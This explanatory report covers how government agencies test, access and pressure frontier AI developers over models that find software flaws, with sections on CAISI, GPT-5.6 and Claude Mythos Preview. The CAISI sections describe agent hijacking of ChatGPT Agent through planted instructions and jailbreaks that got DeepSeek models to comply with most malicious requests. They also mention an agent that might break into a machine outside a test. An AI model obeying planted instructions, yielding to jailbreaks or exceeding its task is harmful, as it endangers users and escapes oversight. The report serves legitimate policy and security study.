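# How Cybersecurity and Science-Policy Agencies Deal with Frontier AI Developers over Dual-Use Cyber Capabilities

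## The agencies, their legal powers and the capability at issue

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these models can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Government bodies for cybersecurity, science policy and technical standards now deal with the developers over this capability, often before a model's public release.

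In June 2026 two White House advisory offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing a source, identified them as the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and called the request the first of its kind to an American AI company. OpenAI agreed, and explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and did not want this to become the normal way to release a model. It released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

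Neither office has the power to order a software company to do anything, but they still came to shape the release of a commercial product. The models' capabilities help explain how this happened.

### The capability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its makers did not intend. Suppose a web browser copies text from a page into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the text's length. A page with too much text will overwrite the adjacent memory, and usually the browser crashes. But someone who chooses the text carefully can place their own instructions where the browser will run them. An exploit is the input or code that does this reliably. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, or has had no time to fix, so users have no patch to install.

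Modern browsers have several layers of defence, so a full attack has to chain several flaws together. OpenAI reports that in tests on Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working chain on its own.

Defenders and attackers do mostly the same work. Both read the code, notice a missing length check, build an input that triggers the flaw and work out how much damage it allows. Defenders need that demonstration to persuade the maintainers that the bug is serious and to confirm later that the patch works. Their work differs only after the demonstration, when the defender adds the check and the attacker finishes the exploit and picks a target. The question "could an outsider use this crash to run code?" therefore gives a model very little evidence of who is asking.

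This makes the ability a dual-use cyber capability. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced AI models with sensors, lasers and avionics on this basis. Developers try to separate the two uses by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers over its output and reviewing each account's activity over time. OpenAI concedes that these safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work, because defensive and offensive activity "can initially look similar".

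Timing matters as much as intent. A defender who finds a flaw must still patch every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. A security executive told Axios in the spring that patching the equipment that runs a cargo ship or a cell tower is much harder than updating software. This difficulty is an argument for a limited release, in which a small chosen group gets the model first and can find and fix flaws before others look for them. But a limited release also keeps the model from defenders outside the group, which was OpenAI's complaint.

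The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how fast their hacking ability is growing. It gives models self-contained hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which would multiply the length almost sixfold in a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May 2026, reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either rate predicted. The institute could not yet say whether they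 marked a faster trend or a single jump.

The estimates of how long a task models can complete are less certain than the finding that this length is growing. AISI had timed human experts on only somewhat more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can barely measure further improvement. The tasks also cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. However, the pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and results from METR, a non-profit that measures models on software engineering, imply 4.2 months. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, then by the time an agency has spent half a year building a test, models will handle tasks more than twice as long as when it started.

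### Who may order what

Ten bodies come up repeatedly in dealings between governments and frontier developers. Most can give orders to someone, or have close institutional ties to a body that can, but very few can give orders to a developer.

| Body | Where it sits | Whom it can order | What it can do with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | US Department of Homeland Security; present form since 2018 | Civilian federal agencies | Take briefings, advise, help spread defensive tools |
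| NSA (National Security Agency) | US Department of Defense | Operators of classified and military systems | Judge a model's cyber capability, if the developer takes part |
| ONCD | Executive Office of the President; act of 2021 | Nobody | Consult and ask |
| OSTP | Executive Office of the President; act of 1976 | Nobody | Consult and ask |
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), with its testing centre CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Nobody directly; its security standards can become binding on federal agencies | Test models by agreement |
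| Bureau of Industry and Security | US Department of Commerce; export-control act of 2018 | Exporters, AI developers included | Require a licence before technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals |
| UK AISI | UK science and technology department; founded 2023 | Nobody | Test by agreement, research safeguards |
| NCSC (National Cyber Security Centre) | GCHQ, the UK signals-intelligence agency | No AI developer | Advise |
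| EU AI Office | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Enforce the EU's AI Act |
| ENISA (EU Agency for Cybersecurity) | EU agency; founded 2004 | Nobody | Advise the EU and its member states |

CISA's powers are the easiest to overrate, because its "binding operational directives" sound as if they could apply to software companies but bind only federal agencies. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security describe such a directive as a compulsory direction "to an agency". The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* gives the power to issue them to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and exempts national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems. The same statute lets the Secretary issue emergency directives, again only to agencies, when a substantial threat is known or reasonably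 suspected. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page lists both kinds, including emergency directives to deal with flaws in Microsoft Exchange and the Windows print service, and a 2017 binding operational directive to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company.

The Kaspersky order suggests that CISA could tell civilian agencies to stop using a particular AI model, and the statute does not require it to warn the company first. CISA could not stop the company from selling that model to everyone else. In the private sector, under the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* section, CISA gives technical help to operators of critical infrastructure when they request it, and the Secretary recommends protective measures.

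The NSA does roughly for classified and military networks what CISA does for civilian ones. A 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA's director binding authority over those networks as their "National Manager", as the NSA announced at the time. On 12 June 2026, President Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which keeps the National Manager role. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) describes the change as an expansion of NSA authority, though that authority is over government systems.

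The NSA's role in judging AI models comes from a different source, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days earlier. Under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director consults ONCD, CISA and the president's science adviser, then determines which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers choose whether to submit a model, and section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the NSA's determination gives it no power over what happens to a model.

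ONCD's statute, the *National Cyber Director* section of the U.S. Code, makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director also coordinates other agencies, reviews their budgets, and consults private-sector leaders on cybersecurity and emerging technology. That last duty covers talking with OpenAI, but none of the duties authorizes the director to give the company instructions. DeBacker (2021) reviewed each duty in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director* and found only advice and coordination.

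The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) can only ask companies for information unless the president delegates it the power to compel them. The president may lawfully delegate presidential powers to the office because the Senate confirms its director. DeBacker's candidates for delegation include some powers over private companies, such as the Defense Production Act power to make firms hand over information.

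OSTP is in much the same position but has less connection to the subject. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the earlier system of White House science advice (Blevins, 2023, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*). Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the section that follows it, the director's primary function is to advise on the scientific and technological aspects of questions that reach the highest level of government, and the president may assign other functions. The office is small, with a 2023 appropriation of $7.96 million.

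At the Commerce Department, NIST writes standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers hand over voluntarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the same department, runs the export controls, which bind private companies. A developer that discusses a test with CAISI is therefore dealing with a department that can also restrict where the model goes.

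Neither of the two British bodies that handle these models has comparable powers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute as a research organisation whose mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, and the NCSC turns such findings into advice for businesses. In the EU, ENISA is also advisory, while the AI Office holds legal powers over model providers, including those based outside the EU.

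### Six ways to deal with a developer

An agency can do six things with a frontier developer. In order of how tightly each binds the company, it can:

1. Be briefed. The developer describes the model and officials listen. Anthropic briefed CISA and NIST on Mythos Preview, as a company official said in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. The agency knows what the company chose to tell it.
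2. Test the model. Government staff run their own evaluations, and if they do so before the public release, this is pre-deployment testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models both before and after release.
3. Use the model. An agency can turn it on its own networks to look for holes, or help others do so. Executive Order 14409 tells CISA to ease access to covered frontier models, where appropriate, for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. The agency then also has the interests of a customer, and a customer may want early access for itself more than it wants caution.
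4. Advise on safeguards. Officials or government researchers report ways around the model's protections, and the company decides what to fix. AISI counts both safeguards research and work with developers among its tasks.
5. Request a limited release, as ONCD and OSTP did with GPT-5.6. The developer may refuse.
6. Order one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which essentially forced the company to withdraw them from the market, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

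The law clearly distinguishes a request from an order, and a White House official insisted on that distinction in July, telling Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". In practice the distinction is less clear. OpenAI described its limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", so it seems to have concluded that refusing the request would delay it more than agreeing. The Commerce Department had also acted against Anthropic before the request to OpenAI became public. It is plausible that this influenced OpenAI's decision, but that is conjecture.

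### Mandate, expertise and accountability

The same three questions apply to cases of all six forms: what legal mandate the agency had, whether it had the expertise to judge, and who it answered to.

Mandate means the legal basis for what the agency did. An order is easier to assess than a request, because an order requires a statutory power, while officials generally don't need a statute to ask for something. For a request, two useful tests are whether it falls within the duties the legislature gave the agency and whether the company could lawfully have refused. ONCD's approach to OpenAI probably passes both, which would make it lawful but would not show that Congress meant the office to have a say in product releases.

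The test of an agency's expertise is whether it could reach a view on its own evidence or had to take the developer's word. A statute can only partly ensure that expertise. Congress requires CISA's director to have at least five years of relevant experience and extensive knowledge of at least two of cybersecurity, infrastructure security and risk management. But when Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, the nominee for that post had been waiting on the Senate for more than a year, and the administration had cut the agency's staff and funding. When CAISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. That is sensible with a new and complicated system, but it also means the examiners relied on the company whose product they were examining, and the extent of that reliance matters.

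An agency is accountable to those who can make it explain itself afterwards, whether a legislature, a court, a minister or a member of the public with a records request. Its accountability is a poor guide to its influence over developers. The Homeland Security Secretary must give reasons for each emergency directive and report on them to Congress every year, although those directives bind only other parts of the government. ONCD also reports to Congress annually, on threats and the state of national cybersecurity. But DeBacker argued that ONCD's internal papers fall outside the Freedom of Information Act, and that the executive branch would shield it from congressional inquiries as it shields other White House advisers. He expected little oversight beyond what the executive branch would allow.

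OSTP may be more exposed to the same act, because courts have applied it to OSTP's predecessor, the Office of Science and Technology, on the ground that the predecessor had some authority independent of the president. A journalist who asked both offices for the papers behind their joint request to OpenAI might have a legal claim to OSTP's papers but not to the other office's. Outsiders cannot check the NSA's judgements under Executive Order 14409 because the benchmark is classified, and section 5(c) of the order gives a developer who disagrees with them no right enforceable in court.

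## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: voluntary testing and disputed independence

The federal government does most of its pre-release testing of AI models through CAISI, a small unit of NIST that relies on agreements companies choose to sign. Its position in government is also insecure. Since the start of 2025 it has changed its name twice and lost three directors, and news reports in autumn 2026 described its officials as answering to the White House.

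### From safety institute to testing centre

The Biden administration founded the unit in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under the president's executive order on AI. In August 2024, the institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. Later that year, it published joint results with UK AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

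President Trump revoked Biden's order after taking office in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, soon left, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. In February, Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The institute's staff were not invited to the summit. The following week, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss than other civil servants.

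Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation because the institute was so new. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the firings as a threat to the institute's existence that never materialised. It argues for keeping the institute and giving it more money, because the government needs to know what a determined attacker could do with a frontier model and would have to rebuild the same capacity elsewhere if it closed the institute.

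The administration kept the institute but changed its brief. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI was to help companies develop voluntary security standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Its work was to cover cybersecurity as well as biological and chemical misuse. Testing therefore remained part of its job, but Lutnick also wanted CAISI to enhance American innovation and guard against foreign regulation of American companies.

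That second purpose raised an early doubt about CAISI's independence from industry, more than its independence from the White House. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, noted that the old institute had set out to work with academia and civil society as well as companies, whereas Lutnick designated CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She saw the change as another gain for technology companies, though she thought civil society had already struggled to be heard at NIST.

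On 5 May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering advance clearance of new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called it a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

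### What an agreement provides

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the main terms. A developer gives CAISI access to a model before public release, and CAISI may continue testing it afterward. Findings are most useful while the company can still change the model, strengthen its safeguards or plan a limited release. Testing after release is useful because developers keep altering their products and connecting them to new tools.

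Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If the ordinary version of a model refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and completes eight of the rest, testers learn what a user might ordinarily get from the product, but not whether the model could have completed the 90 tasks it refused. That matters if someone later steals the model or finds a wording that gets past its refusals. Testers can use a version without safeguards to find out, but they still need the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards work.

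The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This is useful when the test is secret, for instance because it uses a software flaw that an intelligence agency knows about and the software's maker does not. If CAISI sent such a test to a model on the AI developer's servers, the developer's staff might see the flaw.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. When the institute set it up in November 2024, its members included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI is too small to employ specialists in every kind of attack, so it borrows them from other agencies. Those agencies in turn learn about a model without each having to negotiate with its developer.

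CAISI then shares its findings with the developer. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", and its account mentions no duty to submit a model, no minimum time for testing and no power to delay a release. A company that disagrees with a finding can still release the model on schedule. Executive Order 14409 did not change this and gave NIST only a consultative role.

The Associated Press's November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares CAISI's role with car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. CAISI can run comparable tests on AI models if their developers provide access, but it cannot prescribe anything.

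Companies still have reasons to sign. CAISI's testers have access to classified knowledge, so they can offer tests that no private evaluator could, and companies can deal with one office instead of several. Companies may also expect cooperation to make compulsory rules less likely. But these reasons would not keep a company in the agreement if CAISI's findings began to do it serious harm.

### What the testing has found

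The clearest published result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product from July 2025 that browses websites and carries out tasks on a virtual computer for its user. OpenAI described the case that September. CAISI's engineers had early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. OpenAI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other layers of protection would block an attack.

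CAISI got past those layers by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

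This is good evidence of expertise, since CAISI's engineers corrected OpenAI's judgement of its own product. It is weaker evidence that voluntary testing works when a finding is unwelcome, because OpenAI had good reason to make a quick fix that protected its own customers. Holding back a model found too dangerous to release would be much harder for a developer, and NIST's account of the agreements gives no example of a test that led a company to do so.

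By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of state-of-the-art models that had not yet been released. The total is hard to interpret because brief checks and long investigations count equally. CAISI's findings were also not necessarily the reason those models were unreleased, since the companies may not have finished them.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It was the most detailed comparison CAISI published that year. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's open-weight models, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company to test them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

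DeepSeek's models did worse on security too. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test.

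In these results, the DeepSeek models were less capable at hacking than the American ones but much more likely to comply with requests for it, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. The figures are for 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to the gap in late 2026.

Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. The measurements may be sound, but the result suited a department that promotes American industry. By contrast, NIST's announcement of more than 40 evaluations included no findings about any American model. There is therefore little evidence of whether CAISI would publish damaging findings about an American company.

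In March, CAISI also began a project with OpenMined, a non-profit, on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). This could help because a developer may not want the government to hold its model, and the government may not want the developer to see its tests. CAISI has also started an initiative on standards for AI agents and sought comments on draft practices for automated benchmarks.

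Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. In his example of an agent booking a flight, older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. In a cyber test, evaluators using such methods could overlook that an agent completed its assigned task but also broke into a machine outside the exercise.

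### Money and directors

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. The comparison is rough because the two bodies have different duties and the British one does a good deal of research. But CAISI's budget has to cover standards and the study of foreign systems as well as tests for five leading American developers. Because that budget is so small, CAISI must rely on staff from other agencies and on the developers' engineers.

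Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and reportedly lost the post after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with the company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

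A director who came from one developer and tests its rivals has a conflict of interest, so the White House had grounds to worry. It could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic instead of removing him. His removal sets a harmful precedent if it becomes a rule, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at frontier developers. If the feud was the reason, the precedent is worse, because the next director would know that the job depends on the White House's view of particular companies.

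Chris Fall took over within days. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and the Commerce Department said he brought "the scientific leadership needed", as Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* reports. In June he reportedly took part in talks with Anthropic about restoring access to the models his department had put under export controls. He resigned in July, after three months.

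Officials gave no public reason for the resignation, though a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and that the department expected to name a permanent head in the coming weeks. In November, the Associated Press found that Raman still held both jobs.

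### The halt in publication

In early June 2026, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. The pause was to last while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

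The same sources described a contest over who should evaluate models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more, and the order was a victory for them. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left CAISI out.

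There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of what a model can attack might help a criminal choose a model, and a test loses its value once developers can train on it. But these are reasons to leave out details, and the DeepSeek evaluation gave scores without revealing a working attack. These reasons also don't explain why, as the *Journal* reported, White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they completed the order. The announcement contained no findings, so a dispute over who spoke for the government seems a likelier motive than protecting secrets.

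OpenAI sided with CAISI. It called for the unit to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the quality of CAISI's testing. Companies don't usually campaign for their own examiners. The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that OpenAI did so partly because CAISI's engineers find things it wants to know. OpenAI may also have preferred a civilian tester with no power over releases to security officials who might judge a model risky and delay it. Because of that possible motive, the company's support shouldn't be treated as proof that CAISI is a demanding examiner.

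In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, five months after the instruction, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were promoting private evaluation firms as a check on their own practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing would then have. Companies can limit or end a private firm's access. They can also refuse CAISI, but a public body can at least report to people other than the developer. The public gets little of that benefit while CAISI's assessments stay inside the government.

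### Reporting to the White House

CAISI remains part of the Commerce Department, but control over it has been shifting for some time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account from the news site The Information, published on 12 October. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, to manage the unit with him six months earlier, around April. Cairncross was therefore probably already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

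The Information also reported a plan to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to decisions on AI. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

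On 8 November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, in which CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. This account and the earlier one may describe the same change at different stages. They agree on its direction, even though the earlier one came from inside the administration.

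Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice saw a wider push to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The removal of Burns and the halt in publication lend support to these fears. The reports show that the White House can decide who runs CAISI and what it publishes, but none identifies a finding that officials changed.

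Others argue that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a technical finding has little effect if it reaches the people who negotiate with developers too late, and CAISI's experts would now be working beside them. A request like the one ONCD and OSTP made over GPT-5.6 is likely to be sounder if the people making it understand the tests. As of November, though, CAISI's $10 million in funding had not grown and the director's post was still vacant.

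The two readings are compatible, since CAISI could gain influence and lose independence at the same time. If Kratsios and Cairncross supervise the testers and also decide what to ask of developers, they control the evidence for their own decisions. A tester who thinks the White House asked too much of a developer, or failed to make a request it should have made, would have to tell the people who made that decision. A separate chain of command through NIST would offer some protection, but it depends on little more than the administration's consent. Congress has not made CAISI permanent by statute, although at least one member has proposed it.

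The move could also make CAISI's documents harder to obtain. The Freedom of Information Act covers NIST but may not cover ONCD's internal documents. In a recent dispute, the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the act for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents, in a letter from ONCD.

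## Claude Mythos Preview: which agencies got access and how they used it

CAISI gets access to a model before release only if the developer provides it. In April 2026, every other US agency likewise depended on Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had exceeded AISI's projections. Anthropic withheld it from the public and chose who could use it. The NSA was using it within two weeks of the announcement, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted Anthropic. CISA, which defends civilian networks, still had no access on 21 April.

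### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with a programme for using it defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. News reports usually put the total at about 40, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) refers to roughly 50 initial partners, which is close to the two groups' combined total.

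Participants were to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the cost. Anthropic said Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the company did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon (in June it estimated 6 to 12 months), so it wanted the makers of important software to fix what they could first.

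Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview need outside support because a developer benefits when people think its product is unusually powerful. Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser, and described three that the maintainers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April, but not that the flaw was serious.

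Better evidence comes from a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May, which ProPublica describes in *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. An engineer asked whether Mythos had lived up to the hype, and a manager said it had. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. It was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and managers were working to a deadline of 31 May, when they expected the rest of the world to catch up. Defenders lose much of the benefit of a limited release if they can't write patches quickly enough.

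The evidence on attacks is weaker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the UK's AISI tested the model in a simulated environment but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed in attacking well-defended systems.

No agency had ordered Anthropic to withhold the model, and none had a legal right to access it. An agency or hospital that wanted access had to persuade Anthropic. The company said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. It also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually take over such projects.

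### Which agencies had access in April

Most of what the public knows about access comes from a handful of Axios reports, and many of their sources are anonymous. They give this picture of April 2026:

| Body | Position | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, including NIST | Briefed | An Anthropic official |
| CAISI | Testing the model | Earlier press reports |
| NSA | Using the model | Two unnamed sources |
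| Other parts of the Defense Department | Using the model | One of those two sources |
| CISA | Briefed, but without access on 21 April | An Anthropic official for the briefing, two unnamed sources for the lack of access |
| ONCD | Negotiating access for civilian agencies | Axios, without naming a source |
| Treasury | Negotiating access | Axios, without naming a source |

The NSA was reportedly one of the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. Its British counterparts had said publicly that they had access to the model through AISI. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but other participants were mostly scanning their own networks for vulnerabilities.

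It is also unclear why CISA lacked access. Spokespeople for the agency and for Anthropic declined to comment, and Axios did not know whether turmoil at the agency had played a part. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from its next budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". In March, the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* had concluded that the staff losses had reduced the agency's operational readiness. A staff shortage could explain a slow start, because people have to separate the model's real findings from its false alarms and get the real ones fixed.

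Politics is another possible explanation. The administration had spent a year moving influence from CISA to ONCD, and ONCD's head, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies. CISA may have been waiting for others to finish negotiating. Several people also declined to discuss Mythos with Axios because of the litigation between Anthropic and the government. None of the reports suggests that Anthropic turned CISA down.

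### What the gap meant for infrastructure operators

CISA's lack of access mattered most to organisations such as water utilities and gas suppliers, which often run old equipment and have few security staff. Axios reported that CISA would typically take a leading role in working out how a model like Mythos could help them. Their security teams also look to the agency to share threat intelligence and help them decide what to fix first. After a briefing, CISA could pass on what Anthropic had told it, but without access it could not run the model on a pumping station's control software and tell utilities what it found.

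Meanwhile, the White House was holding calls with technology executives. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, told Axios that turning such conversations into policy would require agencies like CISA and NIST, with staff who could talk to operators and work out how the models would affect them in practice.

A utility that runs Windows still benefits from every flaw Microsoft finds and fixes, provided it installs the updates, but this does little for specialised equipment whose makers were not in the programme. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 June that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented in the first group, and added about 150 organisations to correct this. By then the first group had been at work for at least eight weeks. The reports do not identify an attack that earlier access would have prevented.

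CISA also had to deal with the flaws that AI was finding. It sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly reported flaw a standard number. A Cisco engineer calculated that the programme was receiving 174 reports a day in 2026, up from 132 the year before. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on the programme, said at a conference on 14 April that AI companies should be better represented in it, and a week later CISA still could not use Mythos Preview.

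Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on the models. An aide said the briefings covered the models' consequences for critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees and the White House that same week. The committee oversees CISA, so it was well placed to ask why the agency lacked access, but the aide did not say whether anyone asked.

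### The Pentagon's blacklist

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon demanded the model for "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks broke down in February 2026, and Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

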